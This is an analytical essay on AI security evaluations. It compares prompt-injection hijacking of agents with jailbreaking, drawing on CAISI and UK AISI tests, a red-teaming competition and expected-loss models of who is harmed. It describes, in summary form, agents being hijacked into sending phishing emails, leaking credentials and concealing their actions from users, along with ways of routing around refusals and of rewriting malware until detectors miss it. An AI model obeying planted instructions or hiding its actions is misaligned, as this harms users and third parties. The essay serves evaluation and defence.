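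How well physical controls work depends on what an attacker lacks. Rescorla cites an experiment in which two people with physics doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Obtaining the nuclear material would have been much harder, so a model that explains the design adds little and controls on the material matter a great deal. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easier to get, and the difficulty lies more in laboratory technique. A model that teaches technique could therefore help an attacker more, which weakens the case for relying on physical controls alone.

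Refusals can still help, because many attackers are neither sophisticated nor well funded. Some will give up, and others will settle for a worse tool. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The company does not allege that the researcher meant harm, but the work could have produced a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of request on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged the help they gave to be mostly clerical.

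Downstream defences are also getting harder to maintain. The Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until nothing detected it. Each new detection rule used to gain an antivirus company some time, because attackers had to rebuild their tools by hand. The group's agents could take that time away, and it may be easiest to interrupt them at the model that does the rewriting.

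A refused user can still turn to another model. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had built a way to send whatever Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that an operation may use several companies' models at different stages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. That refusal held, but it doesn't establish that the campaign never went ahead.

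Rescorla is probably right that refusals cannot keep capable attackers from using AI for long. But refusals can delay some of them until open models catch up with hosted ones, and can stop some less capable attackers altogether. The delay gives a hospital several months to repair its software, after which it faces the same attack if it hasn't done so.

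## How security evaluations measure the two weaknesses

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models for both weaknesses. According to NIST, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading US models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

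DeepSeek's model did worse by a factor of about twelve on both the hijacking test and the jailbreaking test, where the rates were 94% and 8%. A reader could easily take the two results for a single finding about poor security. NIST did little to prevent this, because it gave a single warning about developers, consumers and national security without linking either result to any of them. Hijacking is more of a risk to developers and consumers, while jailbreaking is presumably more of a risk to national security.

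The two figures also differ in that only one is a ratio. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company choosing a model for its agents needs to know the actual rates.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the two weaknesses in separate sections, "Agent Security" and "Safeguards", and uses different tests for each. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

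For agent security, CAISI used HijackEval, a private test in which an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The evaluators plant an attack in one of these and check whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, wholly or in part. They used four tasks and three routes (email, calendar and document). For each of the twelve combinations, they tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios, picked the one that worked best against the model being tested, and measured how often it succeeded on separate scenarios. A real attacker would probably also practise first and then use whatever worked. The evaluators used separate scenarios because an attack that did well in practice by luck would otherwise look more effective than it is.

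CAISI also ran a harder test, using software that writes new attacks and refines them against each model. The test covered only one task and one route. CAISI tracked how well the best attack so far worked as the software tried more candidates.

In the safeguards tests, the attacker was the user. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking. Each was a single message that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many such requests also have honest uses. CAISI sent each request as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Automated graders judged whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, since a jailbroken model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful. CAISI graded answers to a set of sensitive biology questions in a similar way, without checking their accuracy.

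The last safeguards test used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build an attack that exploits it. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it refused to continue or its filters blocked it.

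### Resisting hijackers while helping attackers

The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. The attacks written by software seemed to need more tries against it than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed US ones. It refused most of the malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, but answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. It refused none of the 10 exploit-building tasks.

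The zero for public attacks deserves less weight than it seems to. In an earlier exercise with AgentDojo, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote attacks for that model, and these succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the new attacks in a simulated office, but they also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments.

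Even so, a firm choosing an open-weight model to read its mail would be fairly pleased with GLM-5.2. People with out-of-date browsers have less reason to be, because an attacker could get the model's help exploiting those browsers without a jailbreak. The exploit-building tasks had no openly malicious purpose, so no jailbreak was needed to disguise one.

GLM-5.2 did reasonably well on both hijacking and jailbreaking in CAISI's hacking tests, so it isn't simply strong against hijacking and weak against jailbreaking. Its weak point was how much its safeguards covered. A jailbreak test can't measure that, because a jailbreak can only get past a refusal that exists. Whether the model should have refused to build exploits is also debatable. Security teams build them to check their own systems, and a model that refused every such request would be of little use to them. GLM-5.2 wasn't especially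 good at building exploits either. It achieved 21.4% of the available goals on the full ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The jailbreak benchmark from Maple and colleagues shows the same difficulty in its arithmetic. They send a model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, and report the difference as a "resilience gap":

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

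where NVR is the share of answers that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A model that answered every harmful request from the start would have a gap of zero, and so would one that never answered any. For this reason Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

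Three of the five larger models tested had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have refused because they detected the jailbreaks, or the disguised requests may have confused them. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which could have a similar cause. The benchmark leaves out agents and multi-message conversations, so it would miss a user who spreads a prohibited project over many sessions, as the weapons cell in Yemen did.

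Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did much worse in a test designed by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The scores alone don't show whether Z.ai weakened its safeguards between the two releases or Anthropic used better attacks than CAISI's 30 public jailbreaks.

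### Evaluations that leave out hijacking

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm.

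These results are useful to organisations that attackers might target with Kimi K3. They are less useful to a company that wants to run the model as an agent, because they include no hijacking score. The evaluators said that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to selected cyber tests. When CAISI reported on the capability, censorship and adoption of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025, it published no hijacking or jailbreaking score.

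CAISI's mandate may be part of the reason. The centre has since been renamed, and according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its unclassified national-security evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those are mostly dangers to third parties. The centre's job also includes assessing security vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems, which would include hijacking, but a small team short of time might well test for weapons risks first.

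### The hijacking competition

The most detailed public results on hijacking come from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, UK AISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken both.

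Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to insert text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The attacker could read the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack succeeded only if the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of a summary of urgent messages.

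The concealment rule makes the published rates understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted. When only the agents' actions are checked, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 16% of the time, nearly twice its published rate, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 failed between 1% and 3% of the time. Concealment matters because a victim who notices the attack might cancel a payment or change a password in time. But an attacker who wants a client list may not care whether the bookkeeper finds out afterwards.

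The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, submitted or not, which gives about 3% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submitted attacks would give about 13%. Neither figure is the chance that a particular malicious email will work, because an attacker who has found a working attack will presumably send that one and discard the failures. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time.

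Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, because real attackers seldom know so much about an agent's conversation and tools. That is a good reason not to read the rates as real-world frequencies, but "upper bound" seems too strong because the count leaves out unconcealed hijacks and includes so many practice attempts.

The comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute rates. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A firm that runs a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against a stronger one, even if nobody has studied the firm's own agent.

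A firm can't assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack. The researchers found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between the attack success rate and scores on a test of scientific knowledge (r = −0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The developer's training seemed to matter more. CAISI concluded that such comparisons can help deployers choose a model for an agent.

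### Testing with filters on or off

A model's score depends partly on the system it runs in during the test. For the hijacking and safeguards tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the closed US models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models on its own servers without adding filters, as someone hosting them might. CAISI had apparently done much the same with DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the evaluators used downloaded weights instead of the vendor's service.

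This arrangement affects the two scores in opposite ways. A deployer who runs GLM-5.2 doesn't want its agent hijacked, so it has good reason to add filters and narrow the agent's permissions. The bare model's hijacking score therefore probably overstates the danger to that deployer. A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 has no reason to add filters and can also remove the trained refusals, so the bare model's safeguards score understates the danger to potential victims. CAISI likewise calls its safeguards results a lower bound, because it tested only misuse through prompting.

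Tests of capability need filters switched off, because refusals would hide what the models can do. CAISI switched them off when it measured how well US models could build exploits, and UK AISI and CAISI did the same in their comparison with Kimi K3. The high US scores in that comparison reflect models whose filters an attacker has already bypassed, a version most customers never see. A reader who missed the note about settings might conclude that the US models, as sold, were the greater danger to outsiders.

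Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of filters for malicious prompts and found that none did best on every set of test data. Results also depended heavily on the threshold, meaning how suspicious a message has to look before the filter blocks it. If the accountants receive 2,000 honest emails a day and a filter wrongly flags 1% of them, it will hold back 20 client emails every day. The firm would probably loosen the threshold, and some attacks that the filter caught in testing would then get through. The firm therefore needs to know the false alarm rate to interpret an attack success rate measured with a strict filter.

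### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in technical reports, often called system cards, when they release a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection, has subsections on prompt injection. It describes later rounds of the Gray Swan competition, which had run six times by August 2026. Participants now try to steal private data, destroy data, take over systems and trigger unintended payments. All of these harms would fall first on the deployer or the user.

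A developer can also organise the subject by where each defence sits. According to Akinrele and Gowda, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 discussed protections for user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs, and covered prompt injection in browsing and coding. This arrangement makes sense to an engineer, but it doesn't distinguish between the groups of people at risk. One filter on final outputs might stop a hijacked agent from revealing a password and also stop a jailbroken model from explaining how to make a poison.

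Separating attacks by who carries them out helps more, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier Gray Swan competition, gives the example of a user who gets a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. This is direct prompt injection, like the request for another client's file on the accountants' website. The other patient loses privacy, and the clinic is likely to face the complaint. A developer could easily overlook one of these two victims, whichever heading the result was put under.

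### Severity, exposure and victims

An attack success rate doesn't measure how many people could be affected. A model that attackers rarely hijack can still cause more loss than one they hijack often if far more firms use it, or if the firms using it let it handle money. CAISI's evaluations include download counts, which are some evidence of how widely models are used, though not of what anyone did with them. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had.

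The success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In CAISI's five hijacking tasks, the average rose from 57% after one attempt to only 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 would have been close to 100%. The lower figure suggests that attacks almost always failed in some cases and soon succeeded in others. An attacker who can keep sending emails will do well in the second kind of case, and no one can tell from the single-attempt average which tasks those are.

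This is another reason to follow CAISI's advice and report results task by task. An attack with a low success rate can still be a serious danger. Mass theft of the user's files succeeded less often than running a malicious program, but CAISI warned against ignoring it for that reason. Success rates don't measure how much worse a theft is than a harmless email.

Task-by-task results have a further use that CAISI did not mention. They let a reader work out who would be hurt:

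| What CAISI told the hijacked agent to do | Who would probably be hurt |
|---|---|
| Send a harmless email to an unknown address | Nobody |
| Download and run a malicious program | The user and the deployer, and possibly people whose data they hold |
| Send a login code to an unknown address | The user, and the deployer if the code opens its systems |
| Send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day | The people the user is meeting |
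| Email out the five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom | The user and the deployer, along with anyone the files describe |

Even in a test designed around the user, one task in five is aimed mainly at outsiders. The competition's attacks are harder to sort by who is harmed. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions that the user would clearly not want, so every success means that the agent acted against its user, but some can also harm other people. The competition counts a missed contract deadline, which hurts the user's firm, as one success, the same as a backdoor planted in the firm's code, which could hurt everyone who installs the software.

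Jailbreak tests likewise do not measure whether a model's answer leads to harm. CAISI's graders measured how much relevant detail a model gave, which is a better indication of real help than whether it refused. They did not measure whether a criminal could do more with the answer than without it. The centre has drafted guidance on testing for that difference, and NIST is taking public comments on it until February 22, 2027.

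## Estimating and weighing the loss to each group

Estimating the loss from a weakness requires the attack success rate, how often attackers try, how many of their successes cause harm that would not have happened anyway, and how much is lost each time. Estimating this loss separately for deployers, users and third parties shows how much each group would gain if a developer fixed one weakness or another.

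### The formula

The expected loss to a group, meaning its average loss over a period such as a year, is

L_g = Σ_a ( N_a × p_a × q_a × d_{a,g} )

where g is the group and a is a type of attack. N is the number of attempts, p is the success rate, q is the share of successes that lead to added harm, and d is the average loss to that group each time this happens. The Σ means that the results for all types of attack are added together. Only d differs between groups, so the same twenty hijackings can cost a deployer a great deal and outsiders almost nothing.

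*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for criminals' misuse of AI. For each kind of attack, the formula multiplies attempts, success rate and harm per success, then subtracts the result of the same calculation for a world without AI. The subtraction largely serves the same purpose as q in the formula above. It also captures the extra damage when a model worsens an attack that would have happened anyway, which the formula above has to include in d. The paper's formula has a single figure for harm, so it can't show who bears the loss.

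If the accounting firm reimburses a client for a $5,000 loss, the loss moves from the client to the firm, and an estimate that counts it for both is $5,000 too high.

### Which terms are poorly known

Evaluators measure the success rate, p, better than any other term in the formula, although their tests differ from real attacks. The success rate has to use the same unit as the number of attempts, N. If N counts single emails, p is the chance that one email works. If N counts attackers who each send 25 emails, p is the chance that at least one of the 25 works, which is usually higher.

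The number of attempts is much harder to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, while a count of attackers has no such limit. The evidence is also thin, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims can only report the attacks they notice.

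The team also had language models act as experts. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the terms are multiplied together, these differences compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the models'.

For jailbreaks, q is probably the least certain term. A developer can count jailbreak attempts in its own logs, at least for models it hosts, but it can rarely tell from them what a user did with the answer. Measuring q means comparing what people can do with and without a model. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance from NIST's CAISI, covers this kind of comparison ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI). Murray and colleagues start from an attacker who already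 has the model's help, so their estimates don't depend on how hard it was to get past the safeguards.

For hijacking, q is often close to 1 if the attacker's instruction was harmful, because the attacker had no other way into the mailbox that day. It is lower if the attacker would otherwise have stolen a password.

Losses are uncertain even for ordinary cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. The FBI's figure excludes unreported losses and the global estimate includes spending on defence, so neither accurately measures what victims lose.

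These uncertainties greatly affect the results when someone puts real figures into the formula, as Anterola and colleagues did for a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They concluded that keeping the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective access to about 1.5% of what a publicly available model allows, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year in harm. The range in the cybercrime estimate alone would put that figure anywhere from about $13 billion to $133 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. Their finding that the added harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year holds across the whole cybercrime range, but whether the harm from restricted access would also exceed it depends on the inputs.

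### An invented example

Suppose a company offers an AI agent to the public and wants to know which weakness to work on first. All the figures here are invented. Outsiders make 1,000 hijacking attempts in a year, and 2% succeed. Every success causes harm, costing the deployer $20,000, users $5,000 and third parties $1,000. Users make 10,000 jailbreak attempts, and 8% succeed, but only 1% of those successes add any harm. Each harmful success costs third parties $50,000 and the deployer $1,000.

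| | Hijacking | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 800 |
| Successes that add harm | 20 | 8 |
| Loss to the deployer | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Loss to users | $100,000 | $0 |
| Loss to third parties | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Total loss | $520,000 | $408,000 |

Hijackings do more damage in total than jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks succeed forty times as often. The deployer loses fifty times as much from hijacking as from jailbreaking. For third parties, jailbreaking causes twenty times the loss that hijacking does.

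Halving the hijacking success rate would prevent $260,000 in losses, of which $200,000 would have fallen on the deployer. Halving the jailbreak success rate would prevent $204,000 in losses, of which $4,000 would have fallen on the deployer. On these figures, hijacking should come first if the two fixes cost about the same, whether the deployer considers its own losses or everybody's.

### When the ranking flips

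The ranking by total loss is easily reversed. The table shows how much each figure would have to change, with the others held fixed, for jailbreaking to cause the larger total loss.

| Figure | Value in the example | Jailbreaking costs more in total | Jailbreaking costs the deployer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful jailbreaks that add harm | 1% | Above about 1.3% | Above 50% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 10,000 | Above about 12,700 | Above 500,000 |
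| Third-party loss per harmful jailbreak | $50,000 | Above $64,000 | Never |
| Hijacking attempts | 1,000 | Below about 785 | Below 20 |

No one currently knows whether the share of jailbreaks that add harm is 1% or 1.3%, or even 0.1% or 5%. Halving the jailbreak rate would save only $20,400 if the share is 0.1%, but just over $1 million if it is 5%. The deployer's own ranking hardly depends on this share, so the deployer can be fairly sure that hijacking costs it more than jailbreaks do, even if it has no idea which weakness costs everyone more in total.

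The example also assumes that a hijacking costs third parties only $1,000. That figure could be much higher if the agent published software or held medical records. Above $25,000, third parties would lose more from each hijacking than the deployer and users combined, so the claim that hijacking mainly harms deployers and users would be false for that agent.

Halving a success rate may not halve the loss, because lowering it can change the other terms in the estimate. If attackers respond to better safeguards by trying twice as often, the loss stays the same. Safeguards may also deter curious users more than determined attackers. If they prevent 400 of the 800 successful jailbreaks but only one of the eight harmful ones, they save $51,000 instead of $204,000.

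### Whose losses should count for more

Adding up the losses in dollars means choosing to give every group's dollar the same weight, and averages often involve such choices without anyone stating them. For instance, Maple and colleagues used 24 prompts for each of their eleven hazards, so their overall rate counts an unsafe answer about intellectual property the same as one about indiscriminate weapons. SCSP, a US policy organisation, published a framework of AI harms and benefits that lets users set the weights themselves.

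In the example, a fairly small extra weight on third parties' losses would change the answer. If each dollar lost by a third party counted as $1.30 and other losses counted at face value, halving the jailbreak rate would become slightly more valuable than halving the hijacking rate.

If equal losses get equal weight, a $5,000 theft counts the same whether a deployer, a user or a third party suffers it, and an evaluator has to justify each exception. Equal weights are also harder to manipulate, since a company can't make its product look safer by deciding that some victims matter less. However, the same sum is often a greater loss to one victim than to another. A pensioner who loses $5,000 may go without heating, while a large accounting firm will barely notice. This is a reason to give more weight to poor victims in every group, not to any group as a whole. Third parties include banks and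 airlines, and users include people with very little money, so extra weight for a whole group would often miss the people it was meant for.

Losses to people who did not consent to the risk arguably deserve more weight. The accounting firm chose to run an agent, decided what to connect to it and benefits from its work. The pensioners made no such choice and gain nothing from the model that helped the bookkeeper write to them. It seems unfair to treat a risk the firm took for its own profit like one that somebody else imposed on the pensioners.

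One can accept all this and still think that consent affects who should pay for a loss, not how much society should spend to prevent it. If third-party losses counted double, a developer would be right to spend $1.90 preventing a $1 loss, even though paying the victim the full dollar instead would leave everyone better off. I find this argument persuasive when money can repair the loss and somebody will actually pay. Misuse often doesn't meet those conditions, because the victim may never find out that a model was involved, the fraudster may be untraceable, and some injuries can't be repaired with money. Extra weight is easier to defend in those cases, including some where the victim is a user, since the bookkeeper may have had no more say in the firm's choice of assistant than its clients did.

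Losses to people who cannot protect themselves may deserve extra weight, but the formula already reflects some of their vulnerability. A deployer can narrow an agent's permissions or turn it off. A pensioner can be wary of letters that claim to be from the bank but has no control over the model that wrote them, so the model's safeguards may be the only protection before a letter arrives. However, when victims have few defences, more attacks lead to harm and the losses are larger. This raises both q and d, so an extra weight would partly count the same vulnerability twice.

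There is reason to pay more to avoid a rare disaster than its expected cost. Expected cost treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. A society can usually absorb a $100 million loss, but a $10 billion loss might destroy the institutions that would help people recover, and people who die can't be compensated.

Before adding a weight, though, an evaluator should check that the average includes disasters. Suppose each successful jailbreak in the example also had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster costing $1 billion. The 800 successes would add $800,000 to the expected loss, making jailbreaking the much larger problem even without a special weight. If the chance were one in a hundred million, they would add only $8,000, and no existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities.

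When nobody can measure a tiny probability, whoever imagines the worst outcome can win any argument about priorities, even though people lose money to ordinary fraud every day. Giving disasters a special weight makes this easier, and that is the best objection to it.

Murray and colleagues had this difficulty in their own models. They think damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", where a few enormous losses make up much of the average, and that experts find such losses hard to judge by intuition. In two of their nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. They attribute this partly to their use of language models to supply the estimates. Those estimates tended to have narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the figures for a world without AI, so they left out some of the worst outcomes. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may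 prefer to know the chance of losing more than a stated amount. I think giving that probability is better than applying a weight, because readers can see it and dispute it.

Concern about disasters doesn't always favour work on jailbreaks. A hijacked agent that controls part of a power grid could also cause one.

### NIST's people, organisations and ecosystems

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, defines risk much as the formula does, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A chart in the framework divides potential harms into harms to people, to organisations and to ecosystems. *Framing AI risks*, a text version of the chart, lists the contents of each:

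| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| People | Harm to someone's civil liberties, rights or safety; discrimination against a group; harm to society |
| Organisations | Harm to business operations or reputation; security breaches or monetary loss |
| Ecosystems | Harm to the global financial system, supply chains or the natural environment |

These categories help assessors check that they haven't missed any harms, but they don't match the groups in the formula. "People" includes both the bookkeeper whose password leaks and the pensioner who pays a fraudster. "Organisations" includes both the firm that runs the assistant and a hospital that an extortionist attacks with a model's help. A developer could fill in all three categories without saying whether the harm falls on its customers or on third parties.

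NIST recognises the problem and warns that the people harmed "are not always direct users of a system". But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and defines tolerance as readiness to bear risk in pursuit of the organisation's own objectives. That works reasonably well for hijacking, where the accounting firm bears much of the risk it accepts. It works less well for fraud against pensioners, because the organisation is deciding how much risk other people should bear.

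NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, tells organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. This is the one exception to weighing losses, and it applies whichever group would be harmed.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the web edition, the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies already seldom disclose harms that spread across society, such as misinformation, so removing the references could slightly widen that gap in their reporting.

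Separate draft guidance covers only risk to the organisation itself. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a document that would help organisations express technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other business risks. Under that approach, a third party's loss counts only if it also harms the organisation, for example through a lawsuit or bad publicity.

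### CVSS and the systems an attack reaches

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is the official specification, from the non-profit that owns the system. An analyst first rates how easy the flaw is to exploit. The analyst then rates the damage to the "vulnerable system", which contains the flaw, and to any "subsequent systems" that the attack goes on to affect. For each of the two there are three ratings:

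- **Confidentiality:** whether the attacker can read information that should be private.
- **Integrity:** whether the attacker can change information or make it untrustworthy.
- **Availability:** whether the attacker can stop the system from working.

CVSS classifies damage as affecting the "vulnerable system" or "subsequent systems" according to which computer system is harmed, so the two categories don't correspond to the deployer and everyone else. If a stranger hijacks the accountants' assistant and steals client files stored within the same system, the clients' loss counts as damage to the vulnerable system. If the stranger then gets into the firm's separate payroll server, that counts as damage to a subsequent system, even though the firm owns both.

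Jailbreaks fit even less well. When the bookkeeper gets his fraudulent letters, the assistant hasn't leaked or lost anything, and the pensioners' computers are unaffected, so an analyst could reasonably enter "None" for all six ratings. Another might record some loss of integrity because the safeguards failed, but the score still wouldn't depend on how many pensioners paid.

CVSS has a rating for human safety, which applies when exploiting a flaw would predictably cause at least a major injury. The software's supplier can flag this risk, but the flag doesn't change the score. Only the organisation using the software can include the risk in the score, by adjusting it for its own circumstances. The organisation can also adjust the score for how much it depends on a system, judged by the likely effect on itself and on "individuals associated with the organization", such as employees and customers.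 That would include the accounting firm's clients but not the pensioners.

A CVSS score can't serve as the loss term in the formula either. FIRST excludes monetary losses and the number of customers affected from the system's scope. The scores come from experts who compared 270 groups of ratings and ranked them by severity, so a flaw that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

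Some evidence suggests that scores like these do not separate attacks on language models well. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used three language models to rate 56 attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, with CVSS and three other systems. They checked the models' reasoning, then averaged and rounded the ratings. The scores varied little between attacks, but averaging and rounding would hide some real differences, so the finding is weaker than it looks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also argue that such systems suit technical flaws, whereas a jailbreak manipulates a model's behaviour and may leave the software around it untouched. This argument doesn't depend on the scores.

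### What a report broken down by group would contain

An evaluator could start by naming the likely victims of each attack it tests. For hijacking, it would report what the planted instruction told the agent to do and whose money, data or systems the agent could access. For jailbreaking, it would report results for each hazard separately, as Maple and colleagues do. They found that attacks increased unsafe answers most for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons.

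The report would then give success rates for one attempt and for many, list which filters were on, and state how often the model helps with harmful requests without a jailbreak.

The report would next estimate the losses, giving a range for each term and the source of that range. Using the invented figures, if between 0.1% and 5% of jailbreaks could be harmful, jailbreaking would cost third parties $40,000 to $2 million a year and the deployer $800 to $40,000. A single figure of $408,000 would hide both the uncertainty and the difference between the groups. Any weights should come after the unweighted losses, so that readers who disagree with them can apply their own. The chance of a very large loss should be reported separately, because an average would obscure it.

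Evaluators can't produce all of this themselves. Deployers know what they lost in an incident, and developers can see attempts on the models they host, but evidence of third parties' losses is scattered among police forces, banks and hospitals. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on handling AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), sharing information about incidents and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users are still areas for future work. Until information sharing improves, evaluators can still say who each attack would hurt, even if they have to leave the amounts blank.

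## Who gains from preventing each kind of harm

The accounting firm has good reason to pay to keep strangers out of its mailbox. It has much less reason to pay to stop its bookkeeper from writing to pensioners, because the pensioners, not the firm, lose their savings. Economists would predict that each party spends on prevention only until the next dollar saves it just a dollar of its own losses. Companies would then do a lot to prevent hijacking and little to prevent jailbreaking. But Anthropic has spent heavily to stop jailbreakers from getting help with biological weapons, and agents built on every major model can still be hijacked.

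### Why losses to others get too little prevention

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a paper on the economics of accident law, writes the total cost of a risk as

x + p(x)ℓ

where x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and ℓ is the loss if an accident happens. The total is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. A party that bears the whole loss will choose that amount of care for its own sake.

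A party that bears only a share s of the loss will minimise x + p(x)sℓ instead, so it stops spending when another dollar would still prevent 1/s dollars of loss. In the invented example above, the deployer bears about 77% of hijacking losses and 2% of jailbreaking losses. It would therefore stop when another dollar could still prevent about $1.30 of hijacking losses or $51 of jailbreaking losses.

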